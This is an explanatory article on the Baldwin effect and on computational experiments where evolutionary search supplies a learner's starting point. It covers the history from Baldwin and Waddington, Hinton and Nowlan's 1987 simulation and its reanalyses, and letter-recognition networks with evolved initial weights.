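# Baldwin-effect experiments: what happens when selection acts only on a learner's starting point

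## Selection, learning and what gets inherited

The Baldwin effect is the influence of learning on evolution when parents pass on none of what they learned. An animal that can learn a useful trick survives where a relative that can't dies, and its genes spread. Its young have to learn the trick afresh, but learning has still changed which genes become common, and over many generations that can change what the species is able to do at birth. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin described the idea in 1896. Computer scientists took it up after 1987, when Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan published a small simulation of it, and they have since run many experiments on the same plan. In these experiments, an evolutionary search supplies a learner's starting point, the learner learns for one simulated lifetime, and the search keeps or drops the starting point depending on how well the learner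 did.

### Two loops

The search is usually a genetic algorithm or a close relative of one. It works on a population of perhaps a hundred or a thousand candidate solutions, each a string of bits or numbers called its genotype. A program tries out every candidate and gives it a score, called its fitness. Candidates with higher fitness get more offspring in the next generation, regardless of why they scored well. Offspring are copies changed by mutation, which alters a few entries at random, and crossover, which splices part of one parent's string to part of another's. The program then scores the new generation and repeats the process.

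The learner is often a neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called a weight, which sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next unit. Training uses a series of examples to adjust the weights and reduce the network's errors. Programmers normally choose the initial weights, those the network has before training, at random, but a genetic algorithm can supply them instead. The choice can matter a good deal because training starts from these weights and changes them in small steps.

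An evolutionary search over learners has two nested loops. The outer loop is selection, which runs across generations, receives only fitness scores, and changes only what offspring inherit. The inner loop is lifetime learning, the changes an individual makes to itself between birth and scoring. An individual's starting point is everything it has before the inner loop begins. Depending on the experiment, that means initial weights, a learning rate, a whole learning rule, or an internal signal that the learner uses as reward.

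In symbols, the outer loop looks for

$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[F(L(s,T))\big]$$

Here $s$ is a starting point, $T$ is the task that a particular lifetime happens to bring, $L(s,T)$ is the state a learner reaches from $s$ by learning on $T$, and $F$ is the fitness of that state. So the search is after the starting point from which learners, averaged over the tasks they may meet, end up scoring best. (Some experiments add up the score along the way instead of taking it at the end. Then $F$ depends on the whole course of learning, and slow learners lose points.)

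The formula does not include performance at birth, meaning how well an individual does before any learning. A starting point that performs badly at birth but learns fast will therefore beat one that performs decently at birth and never improves. The learning process also doesn't have to aim at $F$. In *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, Turney describes a case from his own work in which the outer loop scored programs on how cheaply they classified examples, while the inner loop only tried to classify accurately, which is easier to learn. He thinks animals are in the same position. No organism can work out whether a given action will raise its expected number of descendants, so it seeks sweet, fatty food instead, and whether that is a good substitute depends on the environment.

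### Three regimes on a number line

Suppose a genotype is a single number, the target is 10, and fitness is 10 minus the distance from the target. Learning can move an individual at most 3 units. The population contains two genotypes, 5 and 8.

Two individuals score 5 and 8 at birth. After learning, the first scores 8 and the second reaches the target, scoring 10. Their offspring's starting points depend on the rule of inheritance.

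| Regime | Score that counts for genotype 5 | Score that counts for genotype 8 | Offspring of 5 start near | Offspring of 8 start near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution without learning | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Baldwinian inheritance | 8 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Lamarckian inheritance | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Evolution without learning is the control condition, in which $L(s,T)$ is $s$. Under Baldwinian inheritance, selection uses the scores after learning, but the offspring inherits the parent's starting point, barring mutation. The child of a parent that starts at 5 also starts at 5 and has to learn the same three units again. Lamarckian inheritance, named after the French naturalist Lamarck, who held that acquired traits pass to the young, writes the learned state back into the genotype. The same parent's child then starts at 8 and reaches 10 by learning, so the family reaches the target in two lifetimes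 without a beneficial mutation.

On this evidence, Lamarckian inheritance is better for one fixed target on a number line. Turney objects that it requires a way to get from the learned state back to a genotype that would produce it. This is trivial when the genotype is a list of initial weights, because the learned state is also a list of weights and the program can copy it into the genotype. In Turney's classifier, the genotype was a string of bits that set the bias of a program for building decision trees, and the learned state was a finished tree. No known algorithm can take such a tree and find a bias that would produce it. The same problem arises when the genotype encodes a learning rule or a reward signal.

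Suppose instead that the target is 10 in half of all lives and 4 in the other half. Without learning, every start from 4 to 10 averages the same score, 7, so selection favors none of them. With learning, the best start is 7, because an individual can reach either target from there and score 10. Lamarckian inheritance undoes this advantage, because an individual that starts at 7 and learns to reach 10 has children that start at 10, and a child whose own target is 4 then gets no further than 7.

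This literature uses "Darwinian" inconsistently. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, a comparison from 2026, uses it for the plain algorithm with neither mechanism added. Turney calls the Baldwin effect "purely Darwinian", meaning that offspring inherit nothing their parents learned.

### Where the idea came from

Biologists of the 1890s had a version of the same problem. August Weismann had argued that changes to an animal's body do not reach its reproductive cells, and many of his colleagues had come to agree. Yet instincts often look like habits that have become inborn. Radick describes in *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900* how Baldwin, the palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn and the English psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan reached the same solution in 1896. Baldwin and Morgan discovered that they shared the idea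 when they both presented it at a meeting in New York.

An animal may be born with part of an instinct, but too little to be useful on its own. If it can make up the difference by intelligence or imitation, it survives, and so do the partial variations it carries. Baldwin called this organic selection. His *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896) argues that a species can survive by learning for as long as the rest of the instinct takes to appear. His example is grasping with the thumb opposed to the fingers. If every youngster that fails to do this dies, the survivors will be those quick enough to learn it, and later generations can keep learning it until some do it by instinct.

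Morgan, in *On Modification and Variation*, explains more clearly why the inborn part should catch up. He imagines the ancestors of the horse using the middle toe more and the side toes less, so that use strengthens the middle toe and disuse shrinks the others. An animal born with a slightly bigger middle toe lets this adjustment "start at a higher level" and go a step further, while one born with a smaller toe starts lower and falls short. These animals correspond to the 8 and the 5 on the number line. A difference between them remains after learning, and selection can act on it. In Morgan's account, modification leads and inborn variation follows "in its wake."

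The best-known experiment, by the geneticist C. H. Waddington, did not involve learning. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, Waddington (1953) heated fruit-fly pupae to 40 °C for four hours. About a third grew into adults with a gap in a particular wing vein or without the vein, a defect that never appeared in unheated flies of the same stock. He bred only from flies with the defect and heated each new generation. By generation 18, more than 96% of the heated flies had it. He also checked some unheated flies from the same line, and the first few with the defect appeared in generation 14. By breeding from such flies, he obtained lines in which 67 to 95% had the defect at an ordinary 25 °C.

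Waddington called this genetic assimilation, meaning that the genotype comes to specify a trait that earlier generations had only acquired. If the trait is learned, descendants are born doing what their ancestors had to learn. He thought the genes responsible were in the stock from the beginning, too thinly spread for any single fly to cross the threshold without heat, and that selection had concentrated them. Genes to Genomes, a genetics site, reports that a later repetition with modern DNA sequencing found that new mutations can also produce the result. Heat can cause some of these heritable mutations by making mobile stretches of DNA move about the genome. On either account, though, the change in a fly's wing does not alter the genes that the fly passes on. The defect had no known benefit for the flies, and Waddington himself selected which ones bred. His flies are therefore good evidence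 that assimilation can happen within a couple of dozen generations, but not that natural selection would favour it in animals that learn.

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson coined the name "Baldwin effect" in the same year. Radick quotes his three-step definition, in which individuals acquire useful changes that they cannot pass on, hereditary factors with similar effects occur in the population, and selection spreads those factors. Simpson thought the effect was possible and may have happened, but that it had no major implications for evolutionary theory. Griffiths, in *Beyond the Baldwin Effect*, thinks he was probably right.

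Researchers also dispute whether assimilation belongs in the definition. Le argues in *Organic Selection and Social Heredity* that Simpson's version became conflated with Waddington's and displaced much of what Baldwin believed. Baldwin thought that in animals that teach and imitate one another, selection could instead break up instincts to leave room for learning. It therefore seems wiser to use the term for the general claim that learning changes which genotypes selection favours, and to treat assimilation as one possible result.

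### What learning buys and what it costs

Turney divides the Baldwin effect into two parts. First, learning can speed up evolution. Second, because learning has drawbacks, selection in a fairly stable environment then favours instinct. He complains that computer scientists had concentrated almost entirely on the first part.

The number line shows both under a harsher scoring rule. Suppose genotypes are whole numbers, and an individual scores 1 if it ends its life exactly on 10 and 0 otherwise. Without learning, every genotype except 10 scores 0, including 5 and 8, so selection can't guide the search until a mutation produces 10. With learning, any genotype from 7 to 13 can reach 10, so mutation has seven numbers to hit instead of one, and the 8 already scores 1. Turney argues more generally that a learner's fitness is roughly the best fitness in its neighbourhood, which smooths out a jagged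 landscape. He adds the condition that small changes in the genotype should mostly make small changes in the individual. He also warns that learning can slow evolution down. Under the original scoring rule, the landscape was already smooth, and learning narrowed the gap between the two genotypes from three points to two.

Under the harsher rule, though, every start from 7 to 13 scores the same because learning masks the differences between them (this is known as the hiding effect), so selection doesn't favour 10 over 7. A penalty for learning makes the scores differ again. If the rule deducts a tenth of a point for each unit moved, a 7 scores 0.7, an 8 scores 0.8 and a 10 scores the full 1. Selection then moves the population towards being born at the answer.

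Turney lists several disadvantages of learning. Trial and error can kill, so it is safer to be born afraid of snakes than to learn to fear them. An animal is vulnerable until it has learned to defend itself. Learning uses energy, or computing time in a simulation. It also needs the right experiences, which an unlucky individual may never have, so selection can favor instinct for its reliability alone, even where learning has no other disadvantage.

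How far selection replaces learning with instinct depends on how much the task varies between lives. Under the smooth scoring rule with two targets, 4 and 10, and the same deduction of a tenth of a point per unit, a start at 7 averages 9.7 and a start at 10 averages 8.35. The learner that starts at 7 loses points to learning in every life, but selection still keeps learning because no inborn answer would be right often enough.

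The same kind of search, with the same learner, can produce two different results. When there is one fixed target and a fitness penalty for learning it, selection specifies the answer and leaves the learner nothing to do. With two targets, selection specifies a good starting point for learning, and each individual has to find its own answer. Anyone who compares the training of an AI system with evolution has to say which of these they mean, and for any particular experiment that depends on what selection specified and what was left to learning.

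## Hinton and Nowlan's simulation of 1987

The first computer experiment on the Baldwin effect had one fixed target and a learner that only guessed. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, chose a case whose combinations are easy to count, and they admit that it is extreme and unrealistic. Other researchers have rerun the experiment many times. They mostly agree about the first few dozen generations, but they disagree about how much of the result was due to learning and whether the original run showed a learned trait becoming inborn.

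### The model

Each individual is a neural network with 20 possible connections, each either present or absent, which gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible patterns. Only one pattern is useful, and the rest are equally worthless.

The genotype has 20 genes, one for each connection, and each gene comes in three variants, or alleles, written 1, 0 and ?. A 1 makes the connection present and a 0 makes it absent. The model works the same way whichever pattern is the good one, so later authors assume that the good pattern has all 20 connections present, which makes a 1 a right gene and a 0 a wrong one. A ? gives the connection a switch that the individual must set for itself.

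An individual learns by setting all its switches at random. If the result is the good network, it keeps those settings for the rest of its life. If not, it tries again, up to 1,000 times. Nothing carries over from one guess to the next, so the individual never gets better at guessing. An individual with even one 0 can't succeed, because the switches can't correct a wrong gene.

If guess number $g$ succeeds, the individual's fitness is

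$$F = 1 + 19\left(1 - \frac{g}{1000}\right)$$

An individual that never succeeds scores 1, while one with twenty 1s needs no guesses and scores 20. Each guess lowers the score of an individual that eventually succeeds by 0.019 points, which is the model's penalty for learning.

The population has 1,000 individuals. In the first generation, the program makes each gene a 1 with probability 0.25, a 0 with probability 0.25 and a ? with probability 0.5. To produce a child, it picks two parents with chances proportional to their fitness, cuts both genotypes at the same random point, and joins the front of one to the back of the other. There is no mutation. Children inherit a parent's ? as a ?, whatever setting the parent found for it.

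Among individuals with no 0s, fitness depends heavily on the number of ?s. The fitness values below are from *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* (Harvey, 1993), and the other two columns are calculated.

| ? genes (all others are 1) | Average guesses needed, with no limit | Chance of success within 1,000 guesses | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | certain | 20.00 |
| 1 | 2 | practically certain | 19.96 |
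| 5 | 32 | practically certain | 19.39 |
| 8 | 256 | 98% | 15.23 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.87 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 22% | 3.14 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% | 1.29 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.01 |

### The needle and the zone around it

Without the ?s, the problem is close to hopeless for selection. A genotype with nineteen right genes scores 1, the same as a genotype with none, so selection has no differences to act on until the perfect genotype turns up by accident. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, counts 50,000 organisms (1,000 individuals over 50 generations), and only one of the 1,048,576 possible genotypes is perfect. If each organism is a fresh random draw, the chance that any of them is perfect works out to about 5%. Hinton and Nowlan compare the good network to a needle in a haystack and report that their evolutionary search without learning never found it.

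With ?s, a genotype can benefit from being nearly right. An individual with fifteen 1s and five ?s is not born with the good network, but it will find it after about 32 guesses and score 19.4. The single perfect genotype is surrounded by about 617,000 others that have no 0s and between one and ten ?s, and each of them has at least a 62% chance of finding the good network (arithmetic). Hinton and Nowlan call this a zone of increased fitness, and they compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

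Very few individuals start inside the zone. Each gene has a 0.75 probability of not being a 0, so a genotype has no 0s with probability 0.75^20, or about 3 in 1,000 (arithmetic). The first generation therefore contains about three individuals with any chance of success. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, estimates that about two individuals per generation succeed at the start, and reports that his simulations agreed. But his formula assumes ten ?s for every candidate. Genotypes without 0s have about 13 ?s on average, and an individual with 13 ?s succeeds only about 11% of the time. Summing over all possible numbers of ?s gives an expected 0.56 successes in the first generation, or roughly one every two generations until selection begins to change the odds (arithmetic).

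One successful individual is often enough to produce others that can succeed. Suppose an individual succeeds about halfway through its guesses and scores 10, while almost everyone else scores 1. The program will then pick it as a parent about 20 times. Most of the children will get a 0 from the other parent. But when the cut falls near one end, the child takes only a few genes from the other parent, and these may all be 1s or ?s. On average, about 16% of the children, or about three of the 20, have no 0s. These children can also succeed, and when two such individuals mate, none of their children has a 0.

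Belew calls the moment when successful individuals begin to find one another an "ignition". The frequencies of the three alleles hardly move until then, and the wait varies a good deal between runs. The 0s then disappear within a few generations. Harvey found that the first successes typically appeared and took off between generations 5 and 15. Turney reads the graph of Hinton and Nowlan's own run as showing no 0s left after 50 generations, with about 55% 1s and 45% ?s.

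### Fewer organisms, about as many trials

Hinton and Nowlan correctly emphasise that their search produced far fewer than 2^20 organisms. But each organism could make 1,000 guesses, so one generation makes up to a million guesses, about as many as there are patterns to try.

A guess by an individual in the first generation is also no more likely to be right than a random pattern. Each connection is right if its gene is a 1, which has probability 0.25, or if its gene is a ? and the switch happens to be set correctly, which also has probability 0.25. The chance is therefore one half for each connection and one in 2^20 for all twenty. On average, a program that drew random patterns would find the good network about as soon, after about a million draws.

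The plain program could stop once it found the good network, but in the simulation the individual that finds it goes on to breed. That individual has no wrong genes, and its children are much more likely to find the network than a random individual is. Some of them also need fewer guesses. Learning therefore lets selection pick out genotypes that are close to the answer, although this takes a great many trials.

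Hinton and Nowlan defend using more learning trials and fewer organisms on the grounds that a trial is faster and takes much less energy than making a whole organism. That seems right for animals, but in a computer, flipping and checking some switches takes about as much work as generating and checking a new string. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, found that 100,000 individuals without learning, starting with equal numbers of right and wrong genes, progressed at about the same speed as 1,000 learners with 1,000 guesses each. On that comparison, ten guesses are equivalent to one extra genotype, so the learners needed a hundredth as many organisms but ten times as many trials.

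### Recognising success

In a footnote, Hinton and Nowlan note that the learner must be able to recognise the good network when it has it. Without this ability, an individual with ten ?s would hit the right settings on one trial in 1,024 and lose them on the next. They therefore write that the ability "must precede the Baldwin effect." They also suggest that some traits now specified genetically were perhaps "once behavioral goals of the organism's ancestors."

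In Baldwin's example of the thumb, an ancestor that could tell a firm grip from a weak one might try different ways of holding a branch until it found a firm one. If its distant descendants place the thumb correctly from birth, the grip that the ancestor searched for has become innate.

Belew thinks the suggestion sounds "almost Lamarckian and perhaps even absurd" if it means an animal knows when its neural wiring is correct. He finds it much more plausible that an animal can recognise when it has found something good.

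In the simulation, however, the programmers set the learner's goal. No gene affected it, so selection could neither produce nor change it. Selection could only determine how much of the answer an individual had at birth and how much it had to find. The goal also matched fitness exactly, because the pattern that made the learner stop guessing was the same one that gave it more offspring. In Turney's classifier, by contrast, the learner aimed at accuracy while selection was based on cost. Hinton and Nowlan's model therefore can't show whether selection would give a learner a goal, or whether that goal would match fitness.

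### Why the question marks persist

Hinton and Nowlan noticed that selection did not eliminate the ?s, even though an inborn 1 is always at least as good as a ?. They explained that there is very little pressure to specify the last few connections, because a learner can set a few switches in a few guesses. The table supports this explanation for the last few connections. Because of the hiding effect, an individual with five ?s is only about 3% less fit than a perfect one.

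It doesn't explain a population stuck at 45%, though. That is nine ?s out of 20, where selection pressure is still strong. By Harvey's figures, going from nine ?s to eight raises expected fitness from 11.6 to 15.2, a gain of about 31%. He could not reproduce the 45% himself. He suggests that a quirk of the original program may have caused it, or that the published graph, which is hand-drawn, was only a rough indication.

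Belew's version levelled off at about 30% ?s and stayed there through 500 generations. He thought the share was heading for zero, but extremely slowly. Harvey shows that this is false in general. He ran the model 20 times for 500 generations each, and the final share of ?s ranged from 6% to 20%, with a mean of about 11%. In 19 of the 20 runs, there was at least one position at which every individual had a ?. Without mutation, a 1 can never come back at such a position, so the share of ?s in those runs could never reach zero.

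He gives two reasons, the first of which is hitch-hiking. The first individual to succeed can score nearly 20 times the ordinary score, and typically, within ten generations, half or more of all the genes in the population descend from it. It passes on its ?s along with its 1s, and the positions of the ?s are accidental. By calculation, the average first success has about eleven ?s, so the population starts its long final stage with many of them.

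The second is genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that occurs because a population is finite. Suppose half the population has a ? at some position and the other half has a 1. Chance will typically move that share by about 1.6 percentage points in one generation. If this is the only position where any ?s remain, selection moves the share by about 0.05 points (a calculated figure). Selection always pushes in the same direction, so its effect adds up, but chance may carry the ? to 100% first. Harvey notes that, without selection, a ? carried by 30% of individuals has a 30% chance of spreading to the whole population.

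Mutation would change the outcome, because it can bring back a lost allele. According to Harvey's equations, a population of size $N$ tends to settle on a single allele at each position if the mutation rate is below $1/(2N)$ per gene per generation, which is one in 2,000 for 1,000 individuals. At higher rates the population tends to stay mixed, with a bias towards the allele that selection favours.

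### Did the answer become inborn?

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, define the effect as a learned behaviour becoming genetically fixed. In the original graph, the wrong genes vanish but the learnable ones (?s) remain. They argue that this shows only that selection favours the ability to learn, which is hardly surprising. Their own typical run looked just like the published one, but at generation 91 a ? took over one position completely, so the population could no longer reach the correct gene at every position. Nothing in the first 50 generations indicated that this would happen.

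They repeated the simulation between 100,000 and 100 million times for each setting, following every run until the whole population had a 1 at all 20 positions or shared some other value at one of them. With the original settings, 16.7% of runs ended with all 1s, so the Baldwin effect in this strict sense does happen in the model. Those runs took 2,026 generations on average, about forty times as long as the original experiment lasted.

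Their complaint about the original graph seems fair. If a single early success with eleven ?s took over the population and nothing else happened, the result would be 55% ?s, and the published figure is not far below that. The complaint is harder to apply to Harvey's longer runs, where on average about 18 of the 20 connections ended up inborn. An animal born with nine tenths of a skill its ancestors had to find by guesswork has surely moved a long way from learning towards instinct, even though most of these runs fail if the standard is complete genetic assimilation.

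Fontanari and Santos also tried different limits on the number of guesses. With very few guesses, almost no individuals succeed, so selection can't favor genotypes that are close to the right one. With a great many, learning is so easy that a genotype with several ?s scores nearly as much as a perfect one. The best limit for reaching a fully inborn answer was about $2^{0.4L}$ for $L$ genes, or roughly 256 guesses for 20 genes, far below the 1,000 in the original simulation.

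They then let each individual inherit its own limit on guesses, drawn at first from 1 to 2,000. Selection favoured high limits, partly because the fitness formula divides the number of guesses used by the number allowed, so each guess reduces fitness less when the limit is higher. Even so, the limits that benefited individuals were not those that would have brought the population to the perfect genotype, because high limits made learning easier and so removed the advantage of being born with the answer.

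Belew had found something similar when he added a crude form of culture. The children of a successful parent guessed each switch correctly 60% of the time instead of 50%. The population found the good network sooner, but the share of ?s rose to about 80% before slowly declining. Individuals who guessed better could tolerate many more unsettled genes.

### The comparison without learning

Hinton and Nowlan gave a second reason why evolution without learning should fail. Even if an individual with a perfect genotype appeared, crossover with an ordinary partner would probably break that genotype up. They wrote that such an individual would have fewer than one perfect child on average without learning, and more than one with it. The biologist John Maynard Smith repeated the argument in *Nature* the same year, and people accepted it for a long time.

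Santos and colleagues worked out the number. A child of a perfect parent is itself perfect if all the genes it takes from the other parent happen to be right. They assume that half the other parent's genes are right. Averaging over the 19 places where the cut can fall, the chance is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{19}\sum_{k=1}^{19}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k} \approx \frac{1}{19}$$

where $k$ is the number of genes that come from the other parent. A perfect individual scores 20 in a population that otherwise scores 1, so it takes part in about 39 of the 1,000 matings. That gives it about two perfect children (arithmetic). It therefore spreads exponentially once it has appeared, and crossover does not stop it.

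Their simulation results are consistent with this. With 1,000 individuals, no learning, and right and wrong genes each starting at a frequency of 0.5, the perfect genotype took over in 14 of 100 runs within 150 generations. In a much larger set of runs followed to the end, it did so in 17.2%, after an average of 174 generations. In the rest, drift usually eliminated the right gene at some position before the perfect combination arose. With a little over 10,000 individuals, the perfect genotype was almost certain to take over. The team also tried a form of crossover that can switch between the parents at several points, and 12 of 100 runs still succeeded.

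An earlier analysis had seemed to point the other way. Fontanari and Meir, in *The Effect of Learning on the Evolution of Asexual Populations*, had studied the question with equations for gene frequencies instead of simulated organisms. Those equations in effect shuffled all the genes in the population afresh in every generation. Starting with a quarter of the genes right, they give about 520 million generations for the right genes to take over. But asexual offspring are copies of their parent, so a good combination stays together. Fontanari and his later colleagues corrected the equations, and the time fell to 15 generations. (This is for an infinitely large population, which contains the perfect genotype from the start.)

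Learners became perfect in 16.7% of runs, and non-learners in 17.2% and much sooner. On these figures learning gave no advantage, but the learners began with a quarter of their genes right and the non-learners with half.

Fontanari and Santos went back to the original frequencies and switched learning off, so that a ? was no more use than a 0. They put the chance that the perfect genotype takes over at about 9 in 100 million, compared with 16.7% for the learners, which is almost two million times higher (arithmetic). They extrapolated the smaller figure from a curve fitted to runs in which more than 34% of the genes were right at the start, so its exact value deserves little trust, but the true chance must be tiny. The mating calculation also changes. If only a quarter of the other parent's genes are right, $\rho$ falls to about 1/57, and a perfect individual has about 0.7 perfect children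 (arithmetic). Hinton and Nowlan's claim is then correct, at least for the first generation.

The fair comparison depends on what should replace the ?s in non-learners. If non-learners have no ? alleles, every gene is a 1 or a 0, and an even split is the natural choice. Hinton and Nowlan seem to have had this in mind, since they compare their result with the 2^20 organisms that evolution alone would be expected to need. If so, their observation was probably sound, because a search of 50 generations would fail about 19 times in 20, but their explanation was wrong. If a ? is instead an unsettled connection that is useless without learning, then a starting frequency of a quarter is right and learning makes an enormous difference. Fontanari and Santos also found that when ?s are rare at the start, learning lowers the chance of reaching the perfect genotype.

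All these percentages are for populations in which every individual is born with the complete answer. The learners do much better if success means that individuals end up with the good network, whether they inherit it or learn it. In all of Harvey's 20 runs, the average number of ?s had fallen to four or fewer by generation 500, and an individual with four ?s and no 0s scores 19.7. Most of the non-learning populations of 1,000 ended up without the good network.

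### How far the result depends on the set-up

Belew remarks that the parameters were "picked carefully". An average starting genotype has ten ?s, which have 1,024 possible settings, close to the 1,000 guesses each individual gets. Santos and colleagues calculate that if the genotype grows to 30 genes and the limit stays at 1,000 guesses, even an arbitrarily large population of learners would take more than 1,000 generations to find the answer. The number of guesses has to grow exponentially with the number of genes to keep the zone within reach.

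Within the 20-gene problem, though, Belew found the model surprisingly robust. Populations of 250 and 4,000 went through the same stages as the original, the smaller ones faster. When he started with more 0s than 1s, the population took longer to start improving but then behaved as usual. The model failed when he changed part of the good pattern every 25 generations. The standard population could not adapt because it had already lost alleles it now needed, and there was no mutation to restore them. Hinton and Nowlan had themselves distinguished the two cases, saying that unpredictable surroundings are a good reason to have learning, but that the Baldwin effect concerns parts of the environment that stay the same.

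Cooperation can also build the zone. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, removed the ?s and put 1,024 individuals into random groups of four. A group succeeds if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member has a 1. The simulation reshuffles groups that fail, up to 20 times, and members of groups that succeed early have the most offspring. Houghton started with 30% of the genes as 1s so that about one group in the whole population would succeed at first.

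The average number of right genes rose quickly to about 16 out of 20, then slowly towards 20. The slowdown has the same cause as the surviving ?s. When everyone has about 16 right genes, a group of four succeeds 97% of the time, so an individual gains very little by having a seventeenth. When Houghton gave an extra breeding advantage to individuals who had all 20 themselves, the population quickly reached 20. Without groups, it made no progress. The search seems to need some arrangement that rewards a partly right genotype, but the same arrangement then weakens selection against the genotype's remaining faults.

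Hinton and Nowlan expected that a better learner than theirs would only strengthen their case. Most learning tasks have more structure than a needle in a haystack, and a learner that improves step by step can use that structure. But if the intermediate steps also raise fitness, evolution can follow them without any learning. Hinton and Nowlan concede something close to this when they say the effect's main limitation is that it helps only in spaces that would otherwise be hard to search. They say that a biologist who thinks natural landscapes are full of gentle hills will find the effect of little interest.

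Hinton and Nowlan reply in another footnote that evolution works, which is a good reason to believe that the landscape has hills. But the animals we see evolving already learn and develop adaptively, they add, so the hills may be there partly because of that. A simulation with a single spike can't settle how often this happens, and researchers took up the doubt again with deep networks in 2018.

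## Letter recognition with evolved starting weights

Hinton and Nowlan's learners guessed until they succeeded, and a failed guess taught them nothing. Three years later, in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, Keesing and Stork replaced the guessing with ordinary neural-network training, which changes the weights after every mistake to make that mistake less likely. They found that a moderate amount of training made the starting weights evolve faster, while a large amount nearly stopped their evolution. Both results depend on how training changes the scores of good starting points relative to bad ones.

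### The networks and their genes

Each network receives a 9-by-9-pixel image of one of the first five letters of the alphabet. The image contains 49 overlapping windows of 3 by 3 pixels, and each window has four fixed detectors, one for each of four orientations. Each of the resulting 196 detectors connects to each of five output units, one per letter, so a network has 980 weights that training can adjust.

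The genotype has 490 bits. For each window and letter, two bits choose which of the four detectors starts with a connection to that letter's unit three times as strong as the others'. Training can adjust the weights more finely than this, so no genotype can reproduce a trained network's weights exactly. Mayley's explanation of how learned traits become inborn, in *No Pain, No Gain* (1996), assumes that such a genotype always exists. That assumption seems stricter than this task needs, since many different sets of weights can recognise the same five letters.

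Training uses the perceptron rule, one of the oldest learning rules for neural networks. The program presents a letter, compares each output unit's response with the correct one, and changes the weights. In its usual form the rule is

$$w_{ki} \leftarrow w_{ki} + \eta\,(t_k - y_k)\,x_i$$

Here $w_{ki}$ is the weight from detector $i$ to the unit for letter $k$, $x_i$ is the detector's activity, $y_k$ is the unit's response (1 or 0), $t_k$ is the correct response, and $\eta$ is a small step size. If the letter is an A and the unit for A stays off, $t_k - y_k$ is 1 and the rule strengthens that unit's connections from every active detector. If the unit for D wrongly switches on, the difference is −1 and the rule weakens that unit's connections from the same detectors. A unit that responds correctly keeps its weights. Each change adds to the previous ones, so a network that starts close to a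 solution usually needs fewer presentations to reach it.

The population has 200 networks. A network's fitness is the number of letters, from 0 to 5, that it classifies correctly after training, and its chance of reproducing is proportional to that number. Inheritance is Baldwinian, with mutation and crossover.

### More training is not always better

Keesing and Stork followed the networks' average score at birth for 100 generations. The networks received no training in one condition and 20 presentations each in another, an average of four per letter. Scores at birth rose faster with training, even though selection used only the scores measured after training.

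Training typically raised a generation's scores only 5% above its scores at birth, which is at most a quarter of a letter. Keesing and Stork conclude that a network's performance depended more on its ancestors' learning than on its own. Even so small an average gain could redirect selection if some networks improved much more than others. For example, if one network in ten goes from two letters to three and the rest stay at two, the average rises by 5%, and that one network would have, on average, 50% more offspring than each of the others.

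They then varied the number of training presentations. After 100 generations, performance at birth was best with an intermediate amount of training and worse with very little or a great deal. Evolution was slowest with 500 presentations, when every network classified all five letters correctly. The population then had the highest possible fitness score even though its performance at birth had not improved, because the score doesn't measure performance at birth.

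Each point in this comparison is the mean of only five runs. Keesing and Stork call the effect significant but report no statistical test, and they don't say how many runs produced the curves of scores over the generations. The failure at the extreme hardly needs a test, because selection can't act on networks that all score 5. Five runs are much weaker evidence for the best amount or the size of the advantage.

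Their main figures are hard to interpret too. They write that the combined system performed twice as well as the genetic algorithm alone, and four times as well when networks received different amounts of training, but they don't define the measure. If they mean the score at birth, which can't exceed 5, then the genetic algorithm alone reached at most 1.25 letters. A network that names one of the five letters at random gets 1 right on average, so the genetic algorithm alone would have done only slightly better than guessing at best.

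The method is also a very inefficient way to build a letter recogniser. Giving 200 networks 20 presentations each in each of 100 generations takes 400,000 presentations, while 500 are enough to train any single network. Keesing and Stork acknowledge that this was an easy problem, with a single minimum for training to find, and they expected bigger advantages on problems with several minima.

### When learning speeds selection up

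Keesing and Stork use two imaginary networks to illustrate how learning can speed up evolution. Network A starts closer to a solution than network B but happens to classify only one letter at birth, while B classifies two. After the same amount of training, A classifies four letters and B still classifies two. Selection therefore favours B by two to one without learning, but A by two to one after this training. If training continues until both networks classify all five letters, selection favours neither.

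That last outcome is an extreme case of the hiding effect, which Mayley named in 1997. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, worked out when learning hides differences between genotypes and when it enlarges them. They describe a genotype by a number $x$ that measures its quality. Its fitness is $f(x)$ without learning and $f(l(x))$ with it, where $l(x)$ is the state an individual reaches by learning. The gain function is the ratio of the two:

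$$g(x) = \frac{f(l(x))}{f(x)}$$

If $g$ rises with $x$, learning speeds evolution up, and if $g$ falls, learning slows it down. A constant $g$ has no effect.

The genotypes 5 and 8 from the number line show both directions. The target is 10, and fitness is 10 minus the distance from it. Suppose half the population has genotype 5 and half has genotype 8, so the average starting point is 6.5. The table compares the earlier learner, which can move up to 3 units, with one that detects the target only from within 3 units and otherwise stays where it is.

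| Learner | Fitness of 5 | Fitness of 8 | Gain for 5 | Gain for 8 | Expected share of offspring from 8s | Expected average start in next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 5 | 8 | – | – | 61.5% | 6.85 |
| Moves up to 3 units from anywhere | 8 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 55.6% | 6.67 |
| Moves only if the target is within 3 units | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1.25 | 66.7% | 7.00 |

Without learning, the average genotype moves 0.35 units in one generation. Both learners take a genotype of 8 to the target, but they differ in how they affect a genotype of 5. The learner that can move from anywhere also improves the 5, which gains proportionally more than the 8, so the average moves only 0.17 units. The learner with the limited range improves only the 8, so the average moves 0.5 units.

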